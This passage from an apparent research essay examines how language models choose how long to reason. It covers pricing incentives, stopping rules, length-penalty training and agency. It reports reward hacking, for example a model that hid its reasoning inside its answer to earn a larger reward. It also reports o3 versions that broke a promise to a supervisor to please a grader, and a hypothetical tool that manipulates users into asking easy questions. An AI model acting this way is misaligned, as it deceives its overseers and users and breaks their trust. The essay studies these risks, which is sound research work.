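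Until recently, changing the level during a conversation could also be expensive. Companies store their processing of earlier messages and charge much less for reusing it. Because the level is part of the prompt, changing it can make the stored work useless. With Fable 5.2, rereading a 100,000-token conversation costs 2 cents with the stored work and 80 cents without it. The difference would pay for 19,500 tokens of reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI have both now added ways to change the level between messages without losing the stored work, so it is practical to use high effort for a difficult question and low effort for the next one.

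OpenAI lets developers send GPT-6 new instructions while it is working, without losing the work it has already done. Running Wu and colleagues' test of corrections on GPT-6 would show whether users can now rely on this feature.

### Who is the user?

The person who sets the effort level is often not the person who asks the question. A company that builds a customer-service assistant on Claude will probably choose a level once, after some tests, and apply it to thousands of conversations. The company is then a designer that fixes part of the computation before its customers ask anything. Anthropic recommends that even programmers who use Claude directly treat effort as a general preference for a type of work rather than reconsider it for each task. If most people keep the default, as seems likely, the provider decides for most of the market how many tokens a gain in quality is worth.

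Within that rate, the model makes the detailed choices. This is some support for self-direction, because companies with plenty of data and a strong interest in costs have chosen to let models vary their reasoning on each request. It is weaker support for runtime metareasoning, since the models may only be following learned habits. It also doesn't show that the models allocate computation well. A developer can't easily buy the alternative, a frontier model with a good stopping rule written by somebody else.

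Cost pressure has not removed user control either. Between 2025 and 2026 the companies removed precise budgets and, on their strongest models, the option to turn reasoning off, but they added higher effort levels, task budgets and the ability to change effort during a conversation. The simplest explanation is that customers know things the model doesn't, such as how urgent a request is and how much harm a mistake would do. Some may also want predictable bills.

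For that last purpose, a signal that the model usually follows is not enough. Avilla (2026) writes that "an unattended agent has no natural stopping point on cost" in *Budgets*, an Anthropic guide to a feature that limits an agent's spending in one session. The developer sets the limit in dollars, and the software pauses the session when the agent reaches it. The developer can then raise the limit to let the agent continue, or leave it paused.

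## What objective does a tool optimize when it selects computations?

In the theory of rational metareasoning, a tool selects computations to maximize the utility of its final decision minus the cost of reaching it, and the selection has no separate goal. A route planner, for example, should examine one road before another only if this is likely to give the driver a better route, or an equally good one sooner. A spending limit doesn't supply this objective, because it only caps what a developer pays.

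The ventilator program that Horvitz and colleagues designed used a single utility for both reasoning and action, so it could handle choices about its own reasoning "just as it does decisions about action in the world". But as Russell and Subramanian point out, a program doesn't have to contain the utility function its designer uses to judge it. We therefore have to distinguish the objective used to judge a tool from what the tool calculates or pursues.

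### Whose utility, and whose costs?

The formula contains one utility and one cost, but a commercial tool has at least a user and a provider. Russell and Subramanian's examples of a steady cost of time include consulting a lawyer and keeping a taxi waiting, where the customer's cost is the lawyer's or driver's income. Likewise, when a company sells reasoning by the token, the user's cost is the company's income.

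Suppose one more unit of reasoning would raise the chance of a right answer from 0.80 to 0.85. A right answer is worth $2 to the user, so the expected benefit is $0.10. The delay costs the user $0.03, and the computation costs the provider $0.04. The table shows what the user and the provider each gain if the tool continues.

| How the user pays | User | Provider | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
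| Flat fee | $0.07 | −$0.04 | $0.03 |
| $0.04 per unit | $0.03 | $0.00 | $0.03 |
| $0.12 per unit | −$0.05 | $0.08 | $0.03 |

If the objective counts both the user and the provider, the tool should continue however the user pays, because a payment only moves money between them. But a provider that has already collected a flat fee saves $0.04 by stopping. A provider that charges $0.12 for continuing gains $0.08, while the user loses $0.05.

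At a price of $0.12, the provider's interest agrees with the joint calculation only by coincidence, since the provider would gain the same $0.08 from a unit that didn't improve the answer. If the user decided instead, they would stop at that price and forgo a unit that is worth running. The user's calculation matches the joint one only if the price equals the provider's cost, and the provider then has to make its profit in some other way.

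*Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that competition doesn't always prevent providers from selling unnecessary reasoning. In the paper's example, one provider's model is right 70% of the time with little reasoning, which costs the provider $0.25 per answer, and 90% of the time with a lot, which costs $1. A rival's model is right 50% of the time at a cost of $0.50, or 95% of the time at a cost of $10. Both providers charge 25% more than their costs, and the user values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02.

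| Better provider's choice | User's value after paying | Provider's profit | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little reasoning | $1.09 | $0.06 | $1.15 |
| A lot of reasoning | $0.55 | $0.25 | $0.80 |

The rival can offer the user at most $0.38, so the user stays with the better provider whichever mode it uses. The provider therefore chooses a lot of reasoning and makes four times the profit, although the user loses more than the provider gains. In experiments with several open models, Artola Velasco and colleagues found that such a market could be up to 19% inefficient. They assume that more computation always earns the provider more profit per answer, which fits payment by the token but not a subscription.

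They propose an auction in which providers bid a price and an expected quality, and the payment depends on how much more value the winner offers than the runner-up. In a simple version of this auction, the better provider in the example would use little reasoning and could charge $0.90. That would leave the user with $0.50, the most the rival could offer without making a loss. The user and the provider would together have $1.15 again, but the user would be slightly worse off than before the auction, so maximizing the total is a different objective from maximizing what the user gets.

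*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) considers charging by the character, which would remove a provider's reward for splitting the same text into more tokens, but acknowledges that the provider could still make its model wordier. Letting a model reason for too long would be much harder to catch than misreporting tokens, which would break the provider's own terms of service and risk its reputation.

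With a flat fee, users have the opposite worry, that the company will use too little computation. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default effort in its programming agent, Claude Code, from high to medium. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that at high effort the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks, and made users' allowances last longer. Some users suspected that Anthropic wanted to save computing power. According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), the company denied that the change had any connection with a shortage of computing power.

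We can't tell from the change itself who was right, because shorter reasoning reduces both the user's delay and the provider's costs. On April 7, Anthropic restored the higher default after users said they preferred more intelligence, and it has since called lowering it "the wrong tradeoff". Most users had kept the medium setting even after the company added notices about how to change it, though Fortune (2026) reported that Pro subscribers couldn't change it in Cowork or the desktop app. Two other mistakes by Anthropic also made Claude worse that spring, so the complaints don't measure the effect of the default alone. Still, for about a month, Anthropic's choice determined the tradeoff between quality and delay for most users.

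### Estimated and true utility

Even if everyone agrees on the objective, a controller can maximize only an estimate of it, because whether the current answer is right is uncertain. In the example above, the extra unit of reasoning corrects a quarter of the wrong answers, reducing the error rate from 20% to 15%. Suppose the tool estimates that its current answer has a 95% chance of being right, when the true chance is 80%. By that estimate, the extra unit would correct a quarter of the remaining 5%, which is worth only $0.025. That is less than the $0.07 cost of delay and computation, so the tool stops and the two parties lose the $0.03 they would have gained.

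*LEV* (2026) reports an error of almost exactly this size. It studies models that can pass a question through the same network layers several times. When a confidence rule stopped one of these models after a single pass, its answers were 94.8% right on the data used to set the rule. On new data they were 78.9% right, though confidence was almost the same.

Confidence is also a poor measure of the value of another pass. In the same tests, it was moderately good at separating right answers from wrong ones, but little better than chance, and sometimes worse, at identifying the wrong answers that more passes would fix. The value of another pass depends on whether it will fix the answer, so knowing that an answer is probably wrong is not enough to decide whether to continue.

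Stopping rules for reasoning models have a similar problem. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) applies two common rules to finished reasoning from five models on five benchmarks. One rule stops when the model's confidence in a trial answer exceeds 0.95, and on average that answer was wrong 44% of the time. The other stops after three identical trial answers in a row, and that answer was wrong 64% of the time. These figures overstate the harm from stopping early, because the models would have got some of the questions wrong anyway.

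The Qwen3 models in *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) were also overconfident in their trial answers. Stopping on confidence alone gave the lowest accuracy of the rules compared. Letting the model give a trial answer and checking whether it then ended its reasoning on its own was more reliable. The model's learned tendency to stop evidently reflected something that the confidence score did not.

A tool that looks things up can make the same mistake about evidence. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) tested models that search for documents in several rounds to answer science questions that require linking several facts. When models stopped without enough evidence, their average accuracy fell to 61.5%. GPT-5 had this fault most severely on questions with three or four links. GPT-4o tended to keep searching when it already had what it needed, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best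 calibrated. All three models are now old, but their results show that tools with the same objective can stop at very different points because their estimates of their own progress differ.

### Rewards that stand in for the objective

A language model learns when to stop from a training reward, which is only a proxy for what users and providers care about. De Sabbata and colleagues based their reward on the value of computation. A common simpler reward gives 1 for a right answer, minus a small penalty for each token, and 0 for a wrong answer. Tokens in wrong answers therefore carry no penalty, so a model that fails after 30,000 tokens gets the same reward as one that fails after ten.

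*Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang et al., 2026) compares several ways of training a small reasoning model. The table shows the model's accuracy and average number of tokens on school mathematics (GSM8K) and a much harder competition (AIME 2025).

| Training | School: accuracy | School: tokens | Competition: accuracy | Competition: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No length penalty | 85.1% | 1,921 | 25.0% | 11,202 |
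| Fixed length penalty | 76.1% | 421 | 23.3% | 10,160 |
| Penalty adjusted to each question | 85.0% | 1,211 | 26.5% | 9,616 |

Part of the trouble with the fixed penalty is that this kind of training compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same question. Suppose two responses out of eight are right, and both take 1,000 tokens. The six wrong ones have no length penalty, so the group's average penalty is the penalty for 250 tokens. Training therefore marks down both right responses as if they were 750 tokens too long, although no right response was shorter. If all eight were right at the same length, it would mark down none of them. The distortion is largest on questions the model rarely gets right. Peng and colleagues' adjusted penalty compares lengths only among right responses and becomes weaker when few responses are right.

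Losing nine percentage points of accuracy on school mathematics could be worthwhile, since it saved 1,500 tokens per question. If tokens cost $1 per million, that saves $0.0015 per question, so the trade is worthwhile only if a right answer is worth less than about 1.7 cents. Anyone who chooses a length penalty is also choosing how many tokens a right answer is worth, perhaps without having calculated it.

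A penalty on length also rewards short reasoning regardless of why it is short. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a system that suggests search queries, says that reasoning may be short because the user's intention was obvious or because the model ignored the input and guessed a popular query.

Models can also earn a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Some researchers tried to save tokens by giving a larger reward for correct answers that had no separate reasoning section. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) reports that a model called AutoThink skipped that section but reasoned at length inside the answer. It still qualified for the larger reward, even though it used an extremely large number of tokens on competition problems.

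Training a model on a reward doesn't even guarantee that it will score well on that reward. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models with a reward for right answers minus a penalty proportional to length. The 4-billion-parameter model's responses became shorter at first, with no loss of accuracy. Later they grew longer again, mainly because the wrong responses got longer. He, Zhou and colleagues suspect that the length penalty had damaged the model's ability to complete a valid solution. When they rewarded length instead, the model wrote more, but in the later stages it increasingly repeated itself in cycles. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) also found excessively long responses when the reward for brevity had either too little weight or too much.

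He and colleagues also found that response length mattered mainly on questions the model got right between a quarter and three quarters of the time. On those questions, accuracy was highest near the usual length of a right response. Their alternative reward compares the shorter half of a group of responses with the longer half, and encourages whichever length was more often right. In tests, one model trained this way used 37% fewer tokens than the untrained version. The training produces a model with better net results even though the reward no longer accounts for the computation that tokens use, since it encourages longer responses on some questions.

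### Does a model pursue its reward?

A model that earns high reward may simply have habits that led to reward in training. It may instead pursue what its developers intended, or the approval of the *grader*, the automated process that scores its responses. All three can produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards the right things.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other read the reverse. Any difference in the copies' behaviour then shows whose preference has more influence. Højmark and colleagues call a model *reward-seeking* to the degree that its behaviour depends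 on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that developed its capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a programming task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
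|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was far more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences. In 14 other programming tests, which involved harmless style preferences such as single or double quotation marks, the model also sided with the grader over users and leadership more often as training went on. Its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

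These versions had no safety training, so these results don't show that the released o3 behaved the same way. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input, so a model may seek reward when programming but not in conversation.

They did not test how long models reason, but their method could be used to do so. One copy of a model would read that graders reward brevity and users want thoroughness, and the other would read the opposite. If the copy told that graders reward brevity reasoned less, the model would be choosing its computations at least partly to score well with the grader. A developer would then have a reason to distrust the model's decisions about when to stop reasoning wherever the grader rewards something different from what the user wants.

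### Is a self-directing tool an agent?

A self-directing tool is still a tool by Karnofsky's test, but Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* counts its choices among computations as a kind of agency. The mathematics supports Gwern's view. *Selecting Computations* formulates the metalevel problem as a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that takes a sequence of actions and collects rewards. Similar equations could describe a robot looking for an exit, with steps across a room in place of simulations.

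A philosopher and a computer scientist reach a more graded answer. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a set of capacities that a system can have to different degrees:

- representing its surroundings, its own state and its options
- directing internal resources, including thought, towards a goal
- assigning expected values to possible behaviours
- choosing between them
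- planning and monitoring itself
- learning from results
- doing all this without outside control

A planner that estimates the value of its next search has several of these capacities to some degree. Chai and Railton count even a robot vacuum cleaner as a very limited agent. They note that people don't usually call image classifiers agents, because classifiers take no actions besides predicting and categorizing. A self-directing tool falls between the classifier and the vacuum cleaner, since it chooses its actions but none of them moves anything in the world.

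On this account, two planners can differ in agency even when they do exactly the same thing for the driver. One follows the stored rule for the airport trip and the other calculates the value of each simulation, so only the second assigns expected values to its options. The driver has no more reason to fear one than the other. Having more of these capacities is therefore not, by itself, a reason for concern.

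Karnofsky had a different worry, that a system might have aims that could set it against its user. He argued that Google Maps doesn't maximize any single quantity. That defence doesn't apply to a planner that explicitly maximizes the value of computation, but the quantity this planner maximizes concerns only one answer. It is how good the recommendation is on the evidence, minus a penalty for the computation used to find it. The planner's score doesn't rise if the driver follows the advice or the company buys more servers, and deceiving the driver wouldn't raise it either. Having this objective therefore doesn't imply that the planner has any aims in the world beyond the answer.

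This argument is convincing for a planner that has such an objective, but small changes to the objective can make it fail. Suppose the company trains the planner on how often drivers accept its routes. Its score then depends on what drivers do, so a computation that finds a more persuasive description of a mediocre route becomes valuable. The planner still only displays information, but influencing the driver now raises its score.

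A tool's incentives also depend on the period over which its score accumulates. Gwern mentions Nick Bostrom's concern that a system built to answer questions might manipulate its users into asking easy ones. In the earlier example, a tool with ideal control of its computation scored 0.95 on an easy input and 0.50 on a hard one. If each question counts separately, the tool can't gain by changing the next one. If training rewards the total over a long conversation, the tool gains 0.45 for every hard question it replaces with an easy one. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a classic reward-seeker as an AI that wants high reward in the current episode. Such a tool would have more reason to manipulate its users if an episode were a year of work with the same customer than if it were one answer. *Fitness-Seekers* also warns that other, similar motivations are at least comparably plausible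 and carry different risks.

The danger also depends on what counts as a computation. A planner that can only search a stored map can't affect anything else, whatever its objective. A language model that can run programs, send requests to websites or start subagents may change the world while working out an answer. Gwern adds that a sufficiently capable system might find harmful intermediate goals while planning how to plan, and carry them out as part of its search. To do that, it would need computations that have effects outside the search, so a designer can reduce the danger by restricting those computations.

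For a controller written by hand, an engineer can settle most of this by reading the code, which shows what raises the score, when the score resets, and which computations are available. For a trained model, the engineer knows the reward and the available computations but not what the model has learned to optimize, so the evidence has to come from experiments like Højmark and colleagues'. One could check, for example, whether a model reasons less carefully when it is given evidence that nobody will grade the answer, or whether its effort changes with the effect an answer will have on later questions. If neither happens, the model might be following a habit or optimizing the quality of its answer, and either would suit a user who wants only a good answer.
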